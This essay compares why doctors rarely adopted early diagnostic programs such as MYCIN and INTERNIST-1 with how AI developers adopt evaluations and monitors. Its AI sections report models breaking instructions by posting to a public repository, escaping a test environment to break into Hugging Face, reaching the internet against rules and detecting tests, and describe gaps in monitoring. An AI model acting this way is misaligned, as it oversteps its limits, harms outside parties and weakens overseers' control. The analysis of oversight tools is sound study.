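# Why doctors rarely adopted probabilistic decision-support systems, and what that predicts for safety tools at AI developers

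## What the two kinds of tool are, and what counts as adoption

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis, a drug and its dose, or a warning about a drug interaction. Researchers built a first generation of these programs in the 1970s. Many were expert systems, which encoded human specialists' knowledge as rules, scores or probabilities. Several matched or beat doctors in tests, yet very few entered routine care. Decades later, *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) still describes the use of AI in front-line healthcare as limited, apart from a few successes.

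Companies that train general-purpose AI models now build tools that test those models for dangerous behaviour, monitor them as they work and block some of what they do. The engineers and managers at these companies may not use such tools routinely, or act on the results. For about fifty years, doctors have rarely used probabilistic decision-support systems, even though the advice was sound, and scholars have proposed many causes. Some of those causes may also apply at AI companies. To work out which ones do, we first need to describe both kinds of tool and define "adoption", which people use to mean several different things.

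### A consultation with MYCIN

MYCIN was an expert system from Stanford University that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a session with a version of the program dated June 1978. The session was about a real patient, a 34-year-old man with meningitis (an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord) who had fallen ill in January 1977.

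The user worked at a keyboard through 43 numbered prompts on the patient's headaches, chest X-ray, spinal fluid, past surgery, burns and much else, and could answer "unknown". The user could also type WHY. At prompt 35, on whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, this displayed the rule behind the question: if the meningitis is bacterial, the smear shows no organism, the patient has had no neurosurgery and is more than ten days old, and the infection began in hospital, there is evidence for *E. coli* with a weight of 0.75, and for some other bacteria, such as *Klebsiella* at 0.5.

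No laboratory result had identified the organism, so MYCIN proposed a treatment to cover four possible organisms. It recommended 3.5 grams of ampicillin every four hours and 119 milligrams of gentamicin every eight, both calculated for a body weight of 70 kilograms. The user struck out ampicillin to see what would happen, and MYCIN gave a second-best plan with penicillin in its place. Its recommendations were specific and came with reasons, but according to an annotation at the top of the session, MYCIN had no part in choosing the patient's actual treatment.

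The US Food and Drug Administration defines decision support more broadly than this example, as any software meant to support the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* defines it more narrowly, as technology that uses a patient's own data to supply relevant medical knowledge at the point of need, which is closer to how this report uses the term. This narrower definition covers MYCIN, a pop-up reminder in an electronic record and a language model that comments on a clinician's notes.

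### A company testing and watching its own model

In this report, an AI developer is a company that trains its own general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Developers' safety tools include evaluations, monitors and safeguards. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, usually before release. A monitor watches a model at work and flags suspicious activity. A safeguard blocks or limits harmful behaviour, for instance by filtering the model's outputs.

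OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an episode that involves all of them. OpenAI had built a model to work alone on hard problems for very long stretches, and had given its own staff limited access to it. Staff then saw unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations had missed. In one case, the model posted results to a public code repository despite instructions to post them only to the company's Slack. OpenAI paused access. It turned the observed failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the work continue if the alarm was false.

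Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor. The company published no counts, so outsiders can't easily assess the size of the improvement.

The categories overlap, since a monitor that pauses a session also acts as a safeguard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists monitoring as one of the company's safeguards. The distinction is still useful for studying adoption, because people can ignore a tool that only informs them much more easily than one that stops the work.

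"Monitoring" also has a broader official meaning. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the word for any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. It contrasts this with evaluation before release, which mostly takes place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use. This report uses "monitoring" only for flagging suspicious activity, but includes flagging it during training and internal tests, where some of the most serious trouble of 2026 began.

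### Four levels of adoption

*The clinical adoption meta-model* (Price and Lau, 2014) distinguishes four levels of adoption after a health information system goes live: availability, use, changed behaviour and changed outcomes. Price and Lau developed the scheme while evaluating a province-wide system in Canada, where the people in charge needed to know which benefits to expect and when. The table restates the levels for both kinds of tool.

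| Level | Decision support for a clinician | Safety tooling at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The clinician has access and the program works where she works | The evaluation or monitor exists and could run on the model in question |
| Used | Clinicians consult it in ordinary visits | Staff run it on that model as a matter of course |
| Heeded | A diagnosis, test or prescription changes because of the advice | Someone pauses, retrains, restricts or delays the model because of the result |
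| Beneficial | Patients do better | Harmful incidents become rarer or milder |

From here on, adoption means routine use in ordinary work, which is only the second row. Staff can adopt a tool and still ignore its output, or follow its output without any benefit.

Each level depends on the one before. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records* describes a similar chain, from opening a record to a better outcome for the patient, in which no step guarantees the next and the odds vary with the setting. Because the losses multiply, a program with no faults can still help in only a small share of visits. As an example with invented numbers, suppose clinicians open a program in half of all visits, follow its advice in half of those, and the advice makes a difference in one in ten of the cases where they follow it. The program then helps in 2.5% of visits.

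A tool can be installed but hardly used. Price and Lau recount a trial by Eccles and colleagues in sixty general practices in north-east England, half of which received guideline software for asthma and angina. After a year the software had made no significant difference to care because, as the usage logs showed, doctors had hardly used it. Use can also change quickly. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) followed a language-model assistant in sixteen Kenyan clinics, where clinicians had to press a button to get advice. They pressed it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits overall, but the rate rose from 4% to 47% over eight months.

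OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the same gap at an AI developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment during internal tests of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning. It ran them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests.

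People can also use a tool without following its advice. In another trial that Price and Lau summarise, Tierney and colleagues showed 201 physicians suggestions for the care of heart patients over a year and found no measurable effect on what the physicians did. The physicians thought the guidelines informative but constraining. A later version of the Kenyan assistant displayed its advice automatically. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had experts review 1,000 of its most serious alerts. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Poor advice cannot explain most of the cases where they didn't follow it fully, since the experts rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. They considered the clinician's response justified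 in only 28.4% of cases.

The nearest example at an AI developer is a warning that came from people. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team noticed that an AI agent was posting on an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of what the team had noticed. The episode shows that a warning can stall inside a company, but it is not evidence of how staff treat a monitor's alarms.

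Finally, people may act on good advice without any visible gain. Van Doormaal and colleagues, again as summarised by Price and Lau, studied electronic prescribing with built-in warnings on two Dutch hospital wards. Prescriptions containing errors became significantly rarer, but preventable harm from drugs did not. In the Kenyan trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients, clinicians with the assistant wrote better treatment plans, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, against 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77 relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is compatible with a modest benefit or with none.

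Benefit is hardest to establish at an AI developer. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But it made this estimate in hindsight, after improving the monitor with the incident in view, and someone would still have had to act on the alert. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access to the long-running model, but it had changed the training, the evaluations, the monitor and the users' controls together, so nobody can attribute this to any one of them. Price and Lau call the extreme case "benefit without use", in which outcomes improve for some other reason while nobody uses the tool. They could not find a clean published example, possibly because evaluators so rarely measure use.

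### How to tell whether a cause carries over

The same three questions apply to each proposed cause of low adoption in medicine. What condition led it to reduce adoption there? Is that condition present at AI developers? Is the observed uptake of safety tools consistent with what the cause would predict?

One reason doctors rarely used these programs was that they had to type in each patient's details by hand, in a different format and vocabulary for every program. In *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, written some fifteen years after their 1978 survey of the field, Szolovits and Pauker said that perhaps the programs' greatest limitation was that they had no convenient access to clinical data and did not fit into the physician's daily routine. This problem arises when the facts of a case are not already in a form the program can read. At an AI developer they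 mostly are, since a model's actions and much of its reasoning exist as text on the company's own computers. Data entry should therefore do little to hold monitors back, which is consistent with OpenAI's wide use of them on internal coding work. It does not explain why monitors were absent from the July tests. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, which suggests that it misjudged where monitors were needed.

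The third question is the weakest of the three because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and much of what outsiders know about their tools comes from the companies themselves. Several causes may also fit the same pattern of uptake. A clear mismatch is more informative than a match because it counts against a cause that seemed plausible.

### Differences between the two cases

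A brief search found no one who has compared medical decision support with AI safety tools in this way, so this report joins two separate literatures. In related work, Price and Lau suggest that their four levels could apply to other fields, such as education. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* describes an eight-stage process that Shortliffe and Davis set out in 1975 for introducing expert systems, and draws on that tradition for today's medical AI. Neither work deals with AI developers, and the analogy has some obvious weak points.

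A doctor receives advice about one patient, whose illness she did not cause. An AI developer examines a product that it made and wants to use or sell, so it stands to lose far more from a bad result than a doctor does from accepting a program's diagnosis. After the July incident, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and reported great cost and delays to its research.

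The recipient of the advice differs too. MYCIN's output went to one person at a keyboard. In the pipeline OpenAI described in August 2026, detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which page human teams about likely violations of critical security boundaries. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The Kenyan clinicians, by contrast, could disregard any suggestion. A company can also make a tool mandatory, and OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which models above a set level of capability use tools.

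Medicine and AI development also differ in who gets hurt. A doctor's mistake harms a patient she has met. The July break-in harmed Hugging Face, and the models also took over part of an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud platform. OpenAI's own customers lost no data, and the outsiders who were harmed had no say in whether the monitors were on.

An AI model, unlike a disease such as meningitis, may also react to being examined. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

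These contrasts are sharpest for the largest companies. Downstream developers, the companies and programmers who build products on someone else's model, are closer to the doctor's position because they must judge a model they did not make. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), based on interviews with 18 practitioners, describes a gap between published safety frameworks and everyday practice, particularly in small companies and open-source projects with few resources. If the medical pattern repeats, it may do so first among downstream developers.

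## How the medical systems turned findings into probabilities

A diagnostic program has to work out which diseases are likely from one patient's findings, but medical knowledge mostly describes which findings each disease produces. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani observed in *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (1992) that most physicians are more comfortable estimating how often a disease produces a finding than how likely the disease is given that finding. The builders of the early programs used several methods to get from the first kind of estimate to the second. Each method placed different demands on the experts who supplied the knowledge and the doctors who entered the patient's details, and all of them had trouble with findings that overlap.

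### Bayes' rule with independent findings

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a disease D after a doctor has observed findings F1 and F2:

P(D | F1, F2) = P(F1, F2 | D) × P(D) / P(F1, F2)

P(D) is the prior, the chance of the disease before anyone looks at the findings. P(F1, F2 | D) is the chance of seeing both findings in a patient who has the disease. The result on the left is the posterior.

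Ledley and Lusted proposed a simplified version for medical diagnosis in 1959. They assumed that the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases, and that the findings are independent given the disease. This means that once we know the disease, the presence of one finding doesn't change the probability of another. P(F1, F2 | D) then reduces to P(F1 | D) × P(F2 | D). This model is now usually called naive Bayes.

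F. T. de Dombal's team in Leeds used Bayes' theorem to help diagnose acute abdominal pain. Their program worked with 55 findings, according to Wyatt (1999) in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*. The team supplied figures from earlier patients for how common each finding was in each of seven diagnostic groups. The doctor filled in a form and got back a printout with a probability for each group.

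As an invented example, suppose 30% of patients with acute abdominal pain have appendicitis. Pain in the lower right abdomen and tenderness at that spot each occur in 80% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of the others. Each finding is therefore four times as likely in patients with appendicitis, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio of 4. For a patient with both findings, the program computes 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.192 for appendicitis and 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.028 for everything else. Dividing 0.192 by the total, 0.220, gives appendicitis a posterior probability of 0.87.

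If every patient with the pain also has the tenderness and nobody else does, the second finding adds no information. The correct figures are then 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 against 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, which give a posterior of 0.63. Naive Bayes still gives 0.87 because it counts the same fact twice. With five copies of that fact, it would give 0.998.

In this example appendicitis is the leading diagnosis either way, and the error only makes the program overconfident. But with a prior of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the correct posterior is 0.31 and the double-counted one is 0.64, so the error changes the leading diagnosis.

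People accepted the independence assumption because the alternative needed far too many numbers. If all 55 findings are yes-or-no and independent, the program needs 55 numbers per disease. Without independence, it needs a probability for every possible combination of findings in each disease. Two findings have four combinations, three have eight, and 55 have 2^55, or about 36 quadrillion. Hospitals don't have enough patients to estimate that many probabilities, and experts couldn't guess them.

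By the early 1970s, critics argued that the errors would become unacceptable once programs moved beyond small, well-defined problems. Heckerman and colleagues cite one group that found a naive Bayes program became less accurate as its builders added findings. The group traced the loss to violations of independence, which one would expect because longer lists of findings contain more overlap. But the Leeds program did well in its trials, so the flaw was evidently tolerable in at least one narrow field.

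### MYCIN's rules and certainty factors

MYCIN's builders at Stanford tried probability first, as Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) describe in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. The team's infectious-disease specialists spoke of evidence that "suggests" or "lends credence to" a conclusion, and the team wanted experts to be able to express this as a number, one rule at a time. They settled on the certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 attached to a rule. A positive factor means the rule's conditions raise the expert's belief in its conclusion, and a negative one means they lower it.

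When a rule applied, MYCIN multiplied its factor by the certainty of the rule's weakest condition. If two rules then supported the same conclusion with factors X and Y, it combined them as

X + Y × (1 − X)

If two rules support the same conclusion with factors of 0.7 and 0.4, the combined factor is 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82, because the first rule falls 0.3 short of full certainty and the second makes up 40% of that shortfall. The program listed organisms with their combined factors, cut the list off at the largest gap between neighbouring factors, and chose drugs to cover the organisms that remained.

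*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* showed that the MYCIN team's original definition of a certainty factor was inconsistent with its formulas for combining factors, and that a consistent definition makes the factor a rescaled likelihood ratio. A factor of 0.82 therefore does not mean an 82% chance. One rescaling that works for supporting evidence is 1 − 1/L, where L is the likelihood ratio. A factor of 0.75, the weight for *E. coli* in the 1978 consultation, then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4. Two rules at 0.75 combine to 0.9375, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 16, or 4 × 4. On this reading, MYCIN multiplied likelihood ratios as naive Bayes does, but without a prior, and it would count the same facts twice when two rules relied on them.

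The formula also approaches 1 quickly. Ten rules with a factor of only 0.2 each combine to 0.89. In the original version, the program subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it, so a single contrary rule could undo all the accumulated support. Buchanan and Shortliffe give the example of eight or nine favourable rules that combine to 0.999. One opposing rule at 0.8 reduced the result to 0.199, just under the cut-off of 0.2 below which MYCIN treated a conclusion as unknown. Around 1977 the team changed the formula for conflicting evidence, and the same case now came out at 0.995.

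None of this did much harm to MYCIN's advice. In 1979 Clancey and Cooper, two members of the project, reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor in the rules to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, the recommended treatment stayed the same in all ten. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three. The main reason seems to be that one antibiotic covers many organisms, so a wrong list often leads to the right drug. That has more to do with treating infections than with certainty factors, and Buchanan and Shortliffe concede that they would have had reason to doubt the method if MYCIN had needed to name a single best diagnosis.

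### Why large rule bases became hard to change

In practice, a rule's effect depended on which other rules were present. This undermined the supposed attraction of rules, which was that an expert could add or correct one without touching the others. For example, two rules with a factor of 0.1 each combine to 0.19, which is below the 0.2 cut-off, so MYCIN ignores the conclusion. Adding a third rule at 0.1 raises the total to 0.27 and the program acts on the conclusion, so whoever writes the third rule has to know about the first two.

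In February 1976, the MYCIN team argued about how to set the certainty factors in its rules. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, had given many of them small factors such as 0.05 and 0.1 so that several weak clues could add up to a conclusion. Clancey objected in an email that changing factors in this range to adjust the program's behaviour violated the principle that a rule is an independent chunk of knowledge. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without hurting the performance of Yu's system. According to a colleague's summary, Yu said he had tuned the scale once, no longer adjusted individual factors, and expected later authors to be able to follow the same guidelines.

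The worry grew as the programs got larger. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits wrote that anyone writing a rule must anticipate how it will interact with every other rule, and that new knowledge often interfered with existing knowledge in ways that were hard to fix. Wyatt uses the phrase "the myth of modularity" and links the resulting maintenance problems to a general disillusionment with if-then rules.

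### INTERNIST-1's points for and against

Jack Myers, a prominent clinician at the University of Pittsburgh, and the computer scientist Harry Pople took on the whole of internal medicine. Their program INTERNIST-1, which Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) describe in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, stored a profile for each of more than 500 diseases, drawing on some 3,550 possible findings. The team judged that real frequencies mostly did not exist in the medical literature, so it used rough scales:

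- Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly a finding points to the disease. At 5, the finding occurs in no other disease.
- Frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding.
- Import, from 1 to 5, is how badly a finding needs an explanation in any patient.

The program converted evoking strength, frequency and import into points. A finding that the disease explained added 1, 4, 10, 20, 40 or 80 points to the disease's score, depending on the finding's evoking strength. An expected finding that was absent subtracted 1, 4, 7, 15 or 30 points, depending on its frequency. A finding that was present but not on the disease's profile subtracted 2, 6, 10, 20 or 40 points, depending on its import.

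For example, an invented patient can be scored against the published profile for alcoholic hepatitis. Chronic alcoholism adds 10 points, jaundice 4, spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin 10, and bilirubin (a bile pigment) in the urine 10. The absence of fever, which most people with the disease have, subtracts 15 points, and one unexplained finding of medium import subtracts another 10. The score is 34 − 25 = 9.

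INTERNIST-1 settled on the leading disease when its score was at least 90 points above its nearest competitor's, however high or low the scores themselves were. A finding that occurs in only one disease was worth slightly less than 90 points. The program counted two diseases as competitors if, roughly, the pair together explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. Otherwise the patient might have both. After settling on a diagnosis, the program set aside the findings that the disease explained and started again on the rest. This allowed it to diagnose several diseases in one patient, which naive Bayes in its usual form could not do. But it could not withdraw a diagnosis when later evidence contradicted it.

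Szolovits and Pauker remarked that the scores looked somewhat like log odds. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so adding points is roughly equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios. Adding points also brings back the double counting. Patients with too much conjugated bilirubin in the blood usually have it in the urine as well, and INTERNIST-1 awarded points for both. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that this made the program give too much weight to the most common explanation for a group of findings.

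### Bayesian networks

For a long time, there seemed to be only two options: assume independence everywhere or specify every combination of findings. In their 1978 survey, Szolovits and Pauker rejected assuming independence as clearly wrong and specifying every combination as hopeless. They later credited Gregory Cooper and Judea Pearl with finding an alternative in the early 1980s. Even in a large set of diseases and symptoms, most have no direct connection with most others, so an expert needs to describe only the connections that exist.

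A Bayesian network records those connections as a graph. Each node is a variable, such as a disease or a finding, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities of the second may depend on the first. The nodes with arrows into a given node are its parents. The probability of any complete set of values is a product with one factor per node:

P(x1, x2, …, xn) = P(x1 | parents of x1) × P(x2 | parents of x2) × … × P(xn | parents of xn)

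In the appendicitis example, we draw arrows from the disease to the pain and to the tenderness, as naive Bayes would, and add an arrow from pain to tenderness because the two overlap. The formula becomes

P(disease, pain, tenderness) = P(disease) × P(pain | disease) × P(tenderness | disease, pain)

The expert now has to say how common tenderness is in patients with and without the pain. Suppose that in appendicitis, tenderness occurs in 90% of patients with the pain and 40% of those without it, and that in other patients the figures are 60% and 10%. Overall, tenderness still occurs in 80% of appendicitis cases and 20% of the others, as before. For a patient with both findings, the products are 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.216 for appendicitis and 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.084 for the rest, so the probability of appendicitis is 0.72. This is between the 0.63 we would get if tenderness only repeated the information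 from the pain and the 0.87 we would get if the two findings were independent.

A network this small takes seven numbers to fill in, as many as a table that makes no assumptions. A larger network can take far fewer than the table. If each of 55 findings depended on the disease and on at most one other finding, the expert would have to supply at most 109 numbers per disease instead of 36 quadrillion.

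There remained the problem of computing an answer. Adding up the probabilities of every combination of the unobserved variables takes impossibly long in a large network. Pearl's methods were efficient when only one path connected any two nodes, but medical networks usually contain loops, as even the three-node example does. In 1988 Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published an exact algorithm for networks with loops. It works roughly as follows:

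1. Link any two parents that share a child, and ignore the direction of the arrows.
2. Add links until every loop of four or more nodes has a shortcut across it.
3. Group the nodes into overlapping clusters in which every node has a link to every other, and arrange the clusters in a tree.
4. Give each cluster a table of probabilities for its own few variables, and enter the patient's findings.
5. Pass summaries between neighbouring clusters, inwards to one cluster and back out again. Every table then holds correct probabilities given all the findings.

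The amount of computation depends mostly on the size of the largest cluster. A cluster of ten yes-or-no variables needs a table of 1,024 entries, but one of 40 needs about a trillion. The method therefore suits networks with few loops. For networks with many loops, researchers used random sampling, which is faster but cannot guarantee accuracy. Wyatt considered the 1988 algorithm the most significant development in handling uncertainty since MYCIN, partly because it can deal with several diseases at once. Szolovits and Pauker add that geneticists studying family trees had published equivalent techniques in 1975, but computer scientists hardly knew of them until much later.

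Shortliffe, MYCIN's principal author, also came to accept belief networks. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman concluded that these networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

### How one expert built Pathfinder

Pathfinder helped general pathologists diagnose lymph-node diseases from tissue under a microscope. It covered more than 60 diseases and over 130 features, and nearly all its probabilities came from one specialist, Bharat Nathwani of the University of Southern California. Measuring them by experiment would have taken too long and cost too much, and some were as small as one in a million.

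The Pathfinder team first built a version that treated features as independent, and later one that used a Bayesian network. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compares the two. Nathwani could not draw a network for so many diseases at once, so he drew small ones, each for telling a few similar diseases apart, and software merged them. This took about 35 hours. The full network contained 74,854 probabilities, but he had to supply only 13,736, and software derived the rest from those. The whole job took about 85 hours, compared with 48 for the simpler version. Even if he spent all the remaining 50 hours on the probabilities, he estimated more than four a minute.

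A pathologist chose features from menus, and Pathfinder returned a list of diseases with their probabilities. On request, it also suggested which feature to look at next, based on how much that feature could improve the diagnosis and the cost of observing it. In one published example, four features narrowed the list to one disease, the early phase of AIDS. The designers deliberately did not let Pathfinder recommend a diagnosis, because the right decision can depend on the patient's preferences. If a patient has a 90% chance of mononucleosis and a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease, whether to treat for cancer depends on how the patient feels about the risks of treating and of not treating.

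The network version did better on 53 test cases. Nathwani, without knowing which version was which, rated its answer clearly higher in 12 of them. Dependencies between features played a part in eight of the 12, but in only three of those eight had the pathologist entered overlapping features, where the network's advantage was that it avoided double counting. In the other five, the gain came from better probability estimates, because it is easier to estimate the colour of a cell's contents for each type of cell than to average over all the types in one's head. Nathwani was judging a program built from his own opinions, so the comparison is better evidence of how faithfully each version reproduced his thinking than of whether he was right.

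Networks also had some of the maintenance problems that plagued rules. In one case the older version did better because somebody had changed a probability from zero and forgotten to fill in the numbers that now depended on it.

### Expert labour and data entry

The table compares what the four systems asked of the people who built them and the people who used them.

| System | What the builders supplied | What the user entered |
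|---|---|---|
| Leeds | Frequencies of 55 findings in seven diagnostic groups, from past patients | A form for each patient |
| MYCIN | About 500 rules, most with certainty factors, written over several years | Typed answers to the program's questions, 43 prompts in the 1978 session |
| INTERNIST-1 | 15 person-years of work on disease profiles | 65 findings in one published case, in a fixed vocabulary, before the program asked its own questions |
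| Pathfinder | About 85 hours for the network and 60 more for the value of each right or wrong diagnosis | Features seen under the microscope, chosen from menus |

At 2,000 working hours a year, gathering the medical knowledge for INTERNIST-1 took about 60 hours per disease, while Pathfinder's network took less than an hour and a half. This comparison overstates Pathfinder's advantage, because Nathwani drew on what he already knew about one kind of tissue, while the Pittsburgh team reviewed the literature for all of internal medicine. Even after 15 person-years, INTERNIST-1 covered only about 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in its field. Miller and colleagues calculated that for a patient with three major diagnoses, the chance that the program covered all three was about 42%.

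Data entry improved much less. Better mathematics reduced the number of probabilities an expert had to supply, but somebody still had to examine the patient or tissue, decide which findings were present and enter them in the program's terms. Mistakes at this stage could matter more than the choice of method. In a separate study that Heckerman and Nathwani describe, a non-specialist pathologist misread or missed so many features that Pathfinder's two versions no longer differed in accuracy when measured against the true diagnosis.

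## How accurate the medical systems were, and how little they were used

If the early programs had given bad advice, doctors would have been right to ignore them and no other explanation would be needed, so accuracy is the first thing to check. The Leeds program for acute abdominal pain offers the best evidence because de Dombal's team tested it on real patients for years, and surgery often shows which diagnosis was correct.

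### The first Leeds trials

The first trial ran from January to December 1971 in one surgical unit at the General Infirmary in Leeds, with 304 patients. A registrar (a surgeon partway through specialist training) examined each patient, and the researchers entered the registrar's findings into the program. The doctors treating the patient did not see the program's diagnosis at the time. Afterwards, the researchers compared the program's and the doctors' diagnoses with the final diagnosis.

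The program's most probable diagnosis was correct in 279 cases (91.8%). The most senior doctor to see each patient was correct in 242 (79.6%), and registrars working from the same findings as the program were correct in 77.0%. The program correctly diagnosed 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis and wrongly diagnosed it in six patients whose pain had no surgical cause. The senior doctors correctly diagnosed 75 and wrongly diagnosed it in 27.

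In some ways the comparison favoured the doctors. The senior doctor often saw the patient hours after the registrar, when the signs had become clearer. The team also counted ten cases against the program that it could not have got right, eight because the disease was not on its list and two because the doctors could not agree on the findings. But the program had the advantage of being tested by the team that built it, in that team's own hospital. The task was also fairly narrow, since almost half the patients had "non-specific" pain, which mostly went away by itself. A program that always gave this diagnosis would have scored 49%.

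The program's accuracy depended on real frequencies from past patients. Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, a commentary on the 1971 trial, recalls that performance dropped significantly when the team tried clinicians' own estimates of the probabilities instead. This is reason for some caution about Pathfinder and other programs built on experts' estimates.

In 1974 de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported much the same result for 552 patients. The program diagnosed 91.5% of them correctly and the senior doctor 81.2%. More surprisingly, the doctors improved during the trial. Before it, 36% of inflamed appendices had burst by the time the surgeon operated, which often means that the operation came too late. This fell to 4% during the trial, and the number of operations in which surgeons found nothing to treat also dropped sharply. After the trial closed in August 1972,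 both figures rose again towards their old levels.

De Dombal and colleagues suggested that the doctors had benefited from constant feedback and from having to record findings in a form the computer could use. A single unit sees few cases of appendicitis in a year, so luck may account for part of the fall from 36% to 4%. The reversal is stronger evidence of a real effect, because a general improvement in surgery would not have stopped when the trial did. Any benefit to the doctors seems to have lasted only while they followed the routine around the program.

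### Eight hospitals, then seven districts

These results came from one hospital, where the doctors may have been unusually enthusiastic about the program. Adams, Chan and colleagues then tested it at eight centres across England, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients (*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, 1986). They recorded 4,075 of the patients before introducing the program and 12,662 afterwards. The program now ran on small desktop computers and compared each new patient with 6,000 earlier ones from 13 countries.

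The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the program was introduced and in 65.3% afterwards. The share of appendices that burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, and the rate of unnecessary operations fell by almost half. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34).

These are before-and-after comparisons without random allocation, and the computer was only one part of what changed. Doctors who had only a structured paper form achieved more than half of the gain in accuracy. Some of the gain also came from doctors making a diagnosis more often. Before the trial, the first doctor to see a patient made no diagnosis in 14% of cases, which counted as an error, and this fell to 2%.

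The program itself did much worse than in Leeds. Its leading diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the cases that doctors or assistants entered and whose outcome was known. Including the cases that doctors had thought too obvious to enter would have raised this to just over 70%. Adams and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the doctors involved, who were more junior than the registrars of 1971. Poorer findings probably led to poorer answers, as with Pathfinder when a non-specialist used it. So a program that is right nine times in ten for its builders may be right only seven times in ten elsewhere. Seven in ten was still useful to junior doctors who had been right less than half the time.

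The trial's organisers encouraged doctors to consult the program straight away for 7,757 patients. Doctors ran it themselves for 3,451 of these patients (44.5%), even with a project leader in every hospital and on-site research assistants to help. The assistants ran it for another 2,298 (29.6%). The trial's published figure for use, 75.1% of these cases, includes use by both doctors and assistants. (The two shares add up to 74.1%, so the published total seems to contain a slip.)

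Dislike was not the reason doctors used the system so little. The team polled 100 users afterwards, and of the 76 who replied, 94.3% thought it should be more widely available. Four disapproved of it on principle. Adams and colleagues recommended wider use across the National Health Service.

Soon afterwards, in 1987, seven health districts in north-west England introduced the program. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, found that only two still used it in routine care after twelve months. They interviewed the people involved and identified three main causes: consultants had not supported it, junior doctors had a negative attitude to it, and there was too little clerical help. The interviewees they name are chief executives, the consultants responsible for the system and clerical staff, so the claim about junior doctors may have come mostly from other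 people. The lack of clerical help is a plausible cause, because assistants had done so much of the work in the eight-centre trial.

Hasman mentions further British studies and a European project in 19 countries that reproduced the improvements. But he concludes that hospitals never used the program on a large scale, probably because it took too much time for such a narrow problem.

### MYCIN against the specialists

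Treatment advice is harder to test than a diagnosis, because surgery cannot show which prescription was correct. MYCIN's developers therefore asked other specialists to judge the program's advice. Victor Yu, who had written its meningitis rules, published the results with Lawrence Fagan and other colleagues in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979).

A study of MYCIN collected ten treatment plans for each of ten patients with meningitis. Five plans came from specialists on the Stanford faculty, and one each came from MYCIN, a specialist in training, a junior doctor and a medical student. The tenth was the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight infectious-disease experts from other institutions then rated every plan without knowing where it came from. A plan counted as acceptable if the expert would have prescribed the same treatment or thought it a reasonable alternative.

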